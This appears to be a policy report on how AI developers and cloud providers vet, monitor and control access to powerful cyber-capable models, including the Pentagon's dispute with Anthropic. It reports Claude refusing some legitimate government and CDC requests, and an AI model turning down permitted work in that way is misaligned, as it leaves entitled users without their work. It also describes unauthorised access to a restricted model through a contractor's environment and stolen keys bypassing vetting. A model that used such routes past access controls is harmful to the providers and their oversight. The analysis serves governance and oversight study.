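| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | An identity or company check and, for individuals, a physical security key for logging in | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
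| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | A company-level review | Fewer refusals on stronger general models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security work |

Approval relaxes only some safeguards. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place for approved security teams, and it forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. Biologists apply through a separate programme. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an administrator enables it and requires further approval for its newer GPT-6 Cyber model.

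Most people lose little by not being approved for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model scored 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific work, while its safeguarded counterpart, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The gap is probably much larger for exploit writing, which those safeguards are meant to block.

### Who checks identity when a cloud company delivers the model?

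Suppose the freight company hires a small security firm to test its network, and the firm wants to use Claude through Microsoft Foundry. The firm's administrator creates an Anthropic account and runs a few commands to prove they control the firm's Azure subscription. The firm then applies to Anthropic, not Microsoft. For Red Team Access, Anthropic checks the administrator's identity and the firm's registration. A small firm without an industry accreditation must also show that at least two of its testers hold suitable certificates and provide a recent test report, work contract or client reference.

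Approval initially covers only the firm's own systems, so the firm needs a second approval for client work, such as using this access on the freight company's network. Under the second approval, only the firm's staff may prompt Claude, and the freight company receives finished reports that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves clients without permission.

Anthropic approves the firm, which then chooses the individual users. For the two higher tiers, the firm may add only members of the team named in its application. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, a firm that exceeds its user limit in the Console loses access in all its approved workspaces until it removes someone. Anthropic's instructions for linked cloud accounts describe no automatic user count, and the firm's administrators control who can log in to those accounts.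 A former employee whose cloud login still worked could look like an approved user.

OpenAI's contract comes closer to naming people. It defines approved credentials as the organisation's ID, its API keys and "specific end user IDs". The customer must immediately report any suspected misuse of these credentials, and must pay third parties' claims arising from violations, without the usual limit on its liability.

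For GPT-5.6 Cyber on Bedrock, OpenAI vets customers and AWS monitors their use. A customer must enrol with OpenAI and then ask its AWS account team for access, according to AWS's *Daybreak Red*. AWS keeps the flagged traffic itself, as it does for most OpenAI models on Bedrock (AWS, 2026), so OpenAI may know who a customer is but not what the customer is doing with the model. OpenAI can withdraw approval at its sole discretion, but it would need AWS or the customer to tell it about misuse on Bedrock, and AWS would have to cut off access there. The contract and AWS's announcement don't explain how the two companies would coordinate this.

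Stolen keys are also a risk, because a thief with a long-lived key to an approved account would get access to the model without passing any check. In its sample instructions for GPT-5.6 Cyber, AWS tells customers to generate a long-term API key, though they have other ways to log in. Anthropic requires organisations in its two higher tiers to turn off API keys in its Console.

Anthropic's programme for using Claude with relaxed cyber safeguards normally requires approved users to accept data retention and human review. But Anthropic says Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flags, so it admits only Bedrock customers who are exempt from retention, and nobody stores their prompts. However, AWS's November documentation describes AWS staff reviewing flagged Fable traffic. Anthropic's explanation may be out of date, or AWS's review may not meet the programme's requirements.

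Approved security users must turn on data sharing with Anthropic before they can use their approval on Google Cloud's Agent Platform. At least for these users, this supports Google's side of the dispute described earlier over who sees the prompts.

An app maker can also forward its users' applications for access to the model's developer. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, which covers older Opus models, tells customers of the coding app that their agreement is solely with Anthropic. Cursor rechecks their approval status every two hours. Because Anthropic's servers do the blocking, Anthropic can presumably end access without waiting for Cursor's next check.

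### Outsiders using Mythos Preview

Vetting customers didn't protect Mythos Preview from a weakness among Anthropic's suppliers. A small group got access through a contractor's environment on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg first reported the case about two weeks later. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, Bloomberg reported that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group had used the model continuously, still had access and had not used it for cyberattacks.

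Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*, a summary of AFP's reporting, the company said it had found no evidence that the incident went beyond that environment, which was separate from the systems for paying customers. The access itself is therefore fairly well supported, but the claim that nobody used it for attacks depends on Bloomberg's account. The reports describe people using the hosted model, not taking its weights.

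Anthropic mentioned no specific change in its April statements. When it expanded Glasswing in June, it required new partners to meet its security requirements before they got access, but didn't present this as a response to the incident. A requirement for partners also wouldn't fix a problem at one of Anthropic's contractors. If Bloomberg's account is right, the access lasted about two weeks, which is more worrying because Anthropic either hadn't noticed it or hadn't managed to stop it.

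### Approving a product instead of its users

A developer can avoid vetting every end user by limiting what those users can get from the model. In August 2026, Anthropic began working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A customer might get a list of suggested fixes but couldn't ask Mythos to write an exploit. The freight company could therefore benefit from the model without applying for approval or employing anyone qualified to use it directly.

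OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak customers from putting its cyber models in anything they sell. It makes exceptions for members of its partner programme, and OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among those members.

This approach suits long delivery chains because the developer needs to examine only one product rather than thousands of users. But a list of flaws helps anyone who receives it, including someone who submitted another company's code. Anthropic says its own scanning product works on "code you own", so preventing this misuse depends largely on how well Anthropic and its partners check ownership. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

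### When the government approved the customers

In June 2026 the US government began deciding who could use some new models. The export control order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to cut off everyone to be sure of complying. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, and restricting access by nationality was technically unworkable. More time would have helped less with cloud customers, because AWS may know which company owns an account but not the nationality of everyone who uses that company's apps.

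The government later switched to approving organisations. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted companies to use Mythos 5 again and removed the licence requirement for their foreign staff, GDN Online reported. Anthropic could check its customers against that list without verifying anyone's nationality. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned first on Anthropic's own services, and cloud customers had to wait for their platforms to restore it, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

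OpenAI released GPT-5.6 under a similar arrangement on 26 June. At first, only about 20 companies got access, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices had asked for a staggered release so that the government could test the model's security. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told staff that approval would happen "on a customer by customer basis". Lutnick then warned OpenAI not to proceed until more agencies had agreed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The process was officially voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

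Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that the 20 partners could reach GPT-5.6 through Amazon Bedrock, among other routes. Buying through AWS therefore didn't exempt a company from needing the government's approval. The press accounts don't explain what the government looked for, whether AWS or OpenAI checked each Bedrock account, or whether a partner could offer the model to its own users. Employees could have enabled so few accounts by hand, but that wouldn't work for a cloud platform's full customer base.

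OpenAI objected that such a process kept its best tools from companies, cyber defenders and international partners, and said it shouldn't become the long-term default. It still accepted the restriction as the quickest way to a wider release. AWS later made GPT-5.6 generally available on Bedrock. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna are now generally available* lists misuse classifiers, continuous monitoring and action against accounts among the safeguards.

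### Identity checks and the people they exclude

OpenAI had already begun checking identities more widely in 2025, when it required organisations to verify themselves before using its latest models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected developers to need a government-issued photo ID and proof that they belonged to the organisation. It suggested that OpenAI wanted to block malicious developers, protect its models from copying and connect harmful prompts to real people.

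These checks don't extend far down the delivery chain. As an analyst told IT Brew (2025), OpenAI's system verified organisations, not individual users, so it wouldn't identify anyone who uses the contract-checking app.

Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme with the checks banks make on their customers. A bank confirms who opened an account, learns what normal activity looks like and examines riskier customers more closely. It can also compare a customer's identity with their transactions, which neither OpenAI nor AWS can easily do alone on Bedrock.

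Stricter checks exclude some legitimate users. Neither company accepts individual applications for its red-team tier, so an independent researcher who writes exploits professionally would have to join or form an organisation. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and if someone fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access.

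Refusals also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security start-up that OpenAI rejects may have to compete with CrowdStrike, which has OpenAI's cyber models in its products. Anthropic reduces this problem somewhat by publishing the evidence it accepts, including alternatives for small firms, and letting rejected applicants reapply after seven days. OpenAI's vaguer criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which gives OpenAI wide discretion to favour established companies.

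### Should developers share their ban lists?

A person banned by Anthropic can still apply to OpenAI. A shared list of banned users would make this harder, especially if companies matched people by identity documents instead of email addresses. But it would require companies to exchange information about people who may have done nothing wrong. Hashing the entries offers limited privacy, because anyone who already has a person's email address can hash it the same way and look for a match.

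Sharing bans also makes each mistake more harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 honest security workers all use the same three developers, and each developer wrongly bans one in a thousand of them, independently of the others. About 300 people would lose one supplier, and probably nobody would lose two. If every ban automatically applied everywhere, those 300 people would lose all three. The problem would be worst for people whose work regularly looks suspicious, such as those who write exploits.

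Competition law is another obstacle. American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its own customers, but competitors who agree to refuse the same customer may be accused of an illegal boycott. The risk would be greatest if the developers all refused a competitor, or a model router that helps their customers switch.

It would be safer for developers to share evidence of specific incidents, such as a stolen account or an attack, and let each company decide what to do. This would catch fewer people than an automatic ban, but a mistake by one company wouldn't immediately cut someone off from every model. The companies would also have to pass on corrections. If Anthropic reversed a ban after an appeal but didn't tell the other companies, the person could keep failing their checks without knowing why.

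## What control is left when the customer is a government?

In June 2026, the US government decided which companies could use GPT-5.6. It also buys models for its own soldiers and intelligence analysts. On the government's classified networks, a developer loses nearly all the powers that hosting normally gives it. It can't read the prompts or suspend a user, and if it objects to a particular use, it may have only a contract to rely on. Anthropic and the Pentagon spent most of 2026 in court over two restrictions in such a contract.

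### From the developer to a classified network

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. That November, Palantir, which makes data analysis software for governments, announced it would offer Claude to these agencies inside its own product on Amazon's cloud. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work, through partners' platforms.

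The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how much control Anthropic keeps over a model it supplies to the Pentagon. Much of this account comes from Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government did not dispute it. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, and the Pentagon and the cloud provider test it before approving it for use. After that, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the Pentagon decides when to install it.

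Suppose an analyst asks Claude Gov to summarise intercepted messages. A monitoring program gives the prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the score and the program can't block the answer. If the analyst then asks for profiles of ten thousand Americans, the model may refuse because of its training. If it doesn't refuse, Anthropic will learn of the request only if somebody tells it.

| Safeguard | Claude bought directly from Anthropic | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
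|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to refuse some requests | Anthropic trains the model, with fewer uses off limits |
| Monitoring | Classifiers can detect misuse and sometimes block it | A program records risk scores that Anthropic can't see |
| Usage policy | Anthropic can enforce it by suspending the customer | Anthropic can't enforce it technically |
| Replacing the model | Anthropic decides | The Pentagon decides |

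This is closer to giving one trusted customer a copy of the model than to the arrangement Shevlane had in mind. Anthropic can still influence only the next version, which it can train differently or decline to supply.

When an agency uses the ordinary commercial model, safeguards designed for the public can get in the way of officials whose job is to study dangerous diseases, and the officials can't fix this without the supplier. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

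### Two restrictions and a deadline

Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon accepted these terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

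In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows things existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

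In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's name for the secretary of defense), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in all the department's AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

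Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here".

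Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the designation, in which he accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in military operations. He later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. If they did propose that, the Pentagon had good reason to reject it, because an officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for a company's approval.

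The memo's other main example was an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor about how Claude was used in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the court press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The California record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the task. Asking the contractor was one of the few ways Anthropic could find out how its model was being used, and the Pentagon then cited the question as a reason to distrust the company.

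### The California ruling

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the conduct is | Sabotage, maliciously adding a function or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding a function, extracting data or otherwise manipulating a system |
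| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in August. Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet Section 3252's definition of a risk. That law is about covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly.

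By August the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had a secret way into deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, but now argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin replied that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on terms. She also noted that Pentagon officials had never explained what milder measures they had considered, although the law requires them to.

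The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier. It also rejected Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no legal basis. Under that ban, a company that used Claude in its customer service chatbot couldn't have sold anything to the military.

### Why the appeals court treated training as a security risk

The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive from the start. In April it refused to pause the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict. In September a panel ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

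The majority's argument depends on the ordinary dictionary meanings of "manipulate" (skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something) and "deny" (declining to allow it). Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude had more than once refused tasks that government users requested. On this reading, Anthropic therefore controls the product in a way that can deny the government some of its functions. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

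Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote off switch. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using systems "trapped in amber". A military that never updated its models would soon fall behind, so the Pentagon has to keep accepting new ones from a company whose views it doesn't share.

That is a fair description of how the technology works. The Pentagon tests each new model with prompts that imitate real tasks, but no set of tests can cover every situation. A refusal that appears only in an unusual kind of operation might go unnoticed until that operation began. Government lawyers in the California case said they feared that Anthropic would make such a change in advance without telling anyone.

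But the same reasoning applies to every developer. OpenAI and Google also release new versions of their models and train them to refuse some requests. If motive is irrelevant, the Pentagon cannot use the definition to tell a dangerous supplier from an ordinary one, and the Secretary has to choose. The majority seemed content with that, and wrote that the President and the Secretary must balance the competing risks.

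Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor that enforces restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to be manipulating its product. Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly objects that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spying into a way to pressure suppliers.

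Henderson's reading seems better to me, mainly because a contract term that both sides have read is hard to describe as a supply chain attack. But the wording of the 2018 law helps the majority. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and it added the word "manipulate". The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's view of the older, narrower law.

The courts disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, while Lin found that it had acted because Anthropic criticised the government in public. The timing doesn't settle this, because Anthropic refused the term and published its criticism on the same day. Michael's memo is better evidence, and it supports Lin's finding. It says the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when the company became "increasingly hostile"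 in the press.

Anthropic's defence was awkward because, to show that it was harmless, the company had to emphasise that it couldn't see or stop anything the Pentagon did with Claude. That also means it couldn't have known whether the Pentagon was obeying the two prohibitions Anthropic had gone to court over.

After the September ruling, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on them, but removing it may be difficult. The department had ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days, but trade groups told the California court that contractors had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with it. A contractor may not know that one of its suppliers used Claude to write part of a program, so a long delivery chain can hide the model from a customer trying to remove it.

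On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent makes a rehearing more plausible than it would be after a unanimous decision.

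### What OpenAI agreed to

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused, but said it had kept three limits: no mass surveillance of Americans, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions about people. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against deliberately using the system to spy on Americans.

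OpenAI relied more on how it would deliver the models. It said they would run only in the cloud, which rules out installing them on a drone. OpenAI would run and update its own safety classifiers, and employees with security clearances would stay involved. If this works as described, OpenAI has more practical control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, although it conceded more in its contract.

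In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He wasn't a neutral judge, because he had just lost the Pentagon's business to a competitor. But outsiders can't check OpenAI's account, because it published only parts of the contract. Its announcement didn't make clear whether the cleared employees can read classified prompts, or what would happen if a classifier blocked a request that a commander insisted was lawful.

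OpenAI's arrangement also fits the D.C. Circuit's definition of a risk at least as well as Anthropic's does. A company that runs live classifiers on a military system can deny the military a function immediately, without training a new model. The Pentagon has agreed to those classifiers, so it has no reason to object now. If it changed its mind, OpenAI would be in the position Henderson described.

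For other government customers, OpenAI relies on approval in advance. Since October 2025, its general usage policy has prohibited national security and intelligence uses without its review. OpenAI learns from such a review who the customer is and what it plans to do, but not what an analyst does a year later, especially through Azure, where OpenAI doesn't see the prompts.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

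Cloud companies can have the same difficulty, even when they own the machines. In August 2025, *The Guardian* and the Israeli publications *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Israel's military intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

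On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith said that Microsoft had examined its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, and had not opened any of the ministry's content because its privacy commitments forbid that. The records supported parts of press reports, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

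Microsoft could therefore see how much the customer bought and where the data was, but it wouldn't look at what the data contained. A large storage bill could come from an archive of phone calls or of satellite images. Smith acknowledged that *The Guardian* had sources with information that Microsoft couldn't get. An earlier review, which Microsoft described in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft said then that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' government clouds.

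Still, once Microsoft had enough evidence, it could act without the customer's consent. It ended some subscriptions and left others running, including those for cybersecurity services. Anthropic could not have done this to the Pentagon, because it had no subscription to switch off. But ending the subscriptions probably didn't stop the surveillance. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

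### Who should decide which lawful uses are acceptable?

The best argument for the government starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can dismiss an AI company's chief executive. Officials also know classified facts that a supplier doesn't. If only a few companies can build the strongest models, their terms of service may limit what an elected government can do. A military also has to know that its equipment will work. An early Lawfare article found serious legal problems with the designation but accepted that Claude raised some concerning questions about vendor reliability.

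However, a requirement that use be "lawful" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The executive often interprets the law first, in secret, and courts may not see a surveillance programme for years, if ever. Legislators who wrote laws before AI assumed that watching millions of people would take an impossible number of officials. A model removes that limit without a vote.

Another argument for the supplier is that Anthropic knows how often Claude makes mistakes, even though it can't judge a military campaign. A manufacturer that thinks its product will fail in some use ought to be able to say so and decline to sell it for that use. Anthropic's refusal also allowed Congress and the public to consider the dispute, and it took away nothing the government already had. At the appeals hearing, Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued that the Pentagon could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet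 the military's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

These positions are easier to reconcile than they seemed in the dispute, because a government can insist on unrestricted tools while a company declines to make them. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth had said there were many to choose from. Ending the contract would have kept elected officials in charge of the military's decisions and left Anthropic's conditions intact. The Pentagon raised a real concern that ending the contract in the ordinary way wouldn't keep Claude out of its subcontractors' products, but Lin pointed out that normal procurement rules appear to cover subcontractors too.

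The argument for letting suppliers refuse is weaker once a model is in use. A company that withdraws a service in the middle of an operation could put lives at risk, whatever its reasons. A contract could reduce this risk by requiring notice and a handover period before a developer withdraws. It could also name someone with a security clearance, perhaps an inspector general, to check the logs for prohibited uses and report breaches to both sides. Anthropic's two prohibitions had no such inspector, so even if the Pentagon had accepted them, Anthropic would have had to trust it to comply.

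## Can a developer afford to enforce its rules against its largest customers?

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, while Anthropic's five largest customers together brought in about $8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A developer that suspends one of its largest customers loses much of the revenue from that customer, which may also take its own users to a rival. So even a developer that can see misuse and has the power to stop it may hesitate.

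### How much depends on a few customers

Anthropic had to disclose its largest sources of income when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Reuters obtained a draft of the prospectus in September 2026. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports, citing Reuters, that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙) puts each customer's share at 12%, which is about $550 million. Anthropic didn't name the two customers in the draft. It warned that many of its largest customers had no long-term contract and could reduce or stop their spending.

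The Information had earlier estimated that Anthropic's two largest customers contributed about $1.2 billion when the company's revenue was running at about $4 billion a year (程, 2026, *Anthropic招股书，全招了*). Some investors guessed that these customers were the coding app Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but nobody confirmed it. The estimate implies a share of about 30%, compared with 24% in the prospectus. Both figures could be right, because the estimate extrapolated a full year's revenue from a short period.

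By 2026, Anthropic's largest customers supplied a smaller share of its much larger revenue. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research profile that draws on the amended prospectus, reports that no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the top five together supplied about 25%. But those five brought in an average of about $1.7 billion each, three times what either of the two largest customers had brought in during all of 2025.

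Dividing Sacra's totals by the number of customers shows how few of them could make enforcement expensive.

| Customers | Number | Average revenue from each |
|---|---|---|
| The five largest | 5 | About $1.7 billion in nine months |
| All that brought in at least $100,000 in a year | More than 11,900 | About $2.2 million a year |
| Everyone else | About 40 million | About $230 a year |

Anthropic can ban almost any one of its customers with a negligible loss of revenue. Even the average business in the middle row supplies less than 0.01% of its revenue. The concern is whether Anthropic can afford to ban a handful of its largest customers, some of which may be apps with millions of users.

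Most of these customers could also leave quickly. Usage fees, which depend on how much a customer uses Claude, made up 79% of revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue for the previous three months.

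OpenAI's dependence on any single customer is harder to measure from outside. Losing one app maker would probably hurt it less, because more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week and many pay OpenAI directly. For most of its history, OpenAI depended far more on one cloud company, Microsoft.

### The cloud companies' overlapping roles

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. They rent it computing capacity, sell Claude to their own customers and develop models that compete with it. They are also customers. Microsoft, for example, puts Claude in its Copilot products.

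| Company | Stake in Anthropic | Anthropic's commitment to buy computing | Where it sells Claude | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% after the share offering | At least $110 billion, up to 2036 | Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS | Nova |
| Google | 13.7% after the share offering | At least $121.3 billion | Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Gemini |
| Microsoft | An investor | $31.4 billion | Microsoft Foundry | MAI |

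The figures for the two stakes come from Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion by October and that Google held an option to buy $10 billion of shares.

Cloud marketplaces supplied 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. That revenue comes from many separate businesses, with more than 100,000 customers running Claude on Bedrock alone. Suspending one of them costs Anthropic no more revenue than suspending a direct customer of the same size. A dispute with a cloud company, however, could put all of Anthropic's sales through that company at risk.

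The cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar that customers spent on Claude through them in 2025, or $351 million in total. Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and the 16 cents as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. But the accounting choice makes little difference to how dependent Anthropic appears to be on the clouds. Subtracting the fees would lower the clouds' share of its 2025 revenue from 47% to about 43%.

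The cloud companies were also responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic warned that a dispute or delay in collecting this money could hurt its cash flow. It also acknowledged that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which could affect how much computing capacity they allocate to it and how hard they promote Claude. Antitrust regulators have taken an interest in these relationships, according to 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026).

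If Anthropic came to believe that AWS was overlooking serious misuse by a large Bedrock customer, its strongest response would be to withdraw Claude from Bedrock. Customers who had done nothing wrong would lose access to Claude there, and Anthropic would lose a large part of its income while still owing AWS for computing. Its agreement with Google similarly requires it to pay the difference if it spends less than it promised. Anthropic would almost certainly negotiate with AWS instead, while relying on it for computing.

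AWS's incentives are mixed. If it suspends a customer's access to Claude, the customer may switch to another model on Bedrock, so AWS could lose less than Anthropic does. But a company that spends heavily on Claude probably also rents storage and servers from AWS, and AWS would not want to lose that business over one model's usage policy.

The investors have less formal power than the size of their shareholdings suggests. Strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company controlled by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board. Amazon and Google therefore get most of their influence from supplying Anthropic with computing and customers.

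Ordinary investors can still apply pressure by selling. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and opened 34% above the offer price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Losing a top-five customer would now show up in quarterly results, and perhaps in the share price. In his commentary on the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to look normal to investors. If so, investors may be less forgiving when the company does make such sacrifices.

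### OpenAI and Microsoft

After a reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Azure was still the only outside cloud that could sell OpenAI's models through an API. OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, 20% according to press reports.

The two companies ended that exclusivity in April 2026, and AWS and Google now sell OpenAI's models too. OpenAI no longer relies on Microsoft alone to reach cloud customers, so it could be stricter with Microsoft if Microsoft failed to act against misuse. But a customer suspended on Azure can now try to buy the same model on Bedrock. Unless Microsoft and AWS exchange information, or OpenAI vets the customer itself, the connection between the two accounts may go unnoticed.

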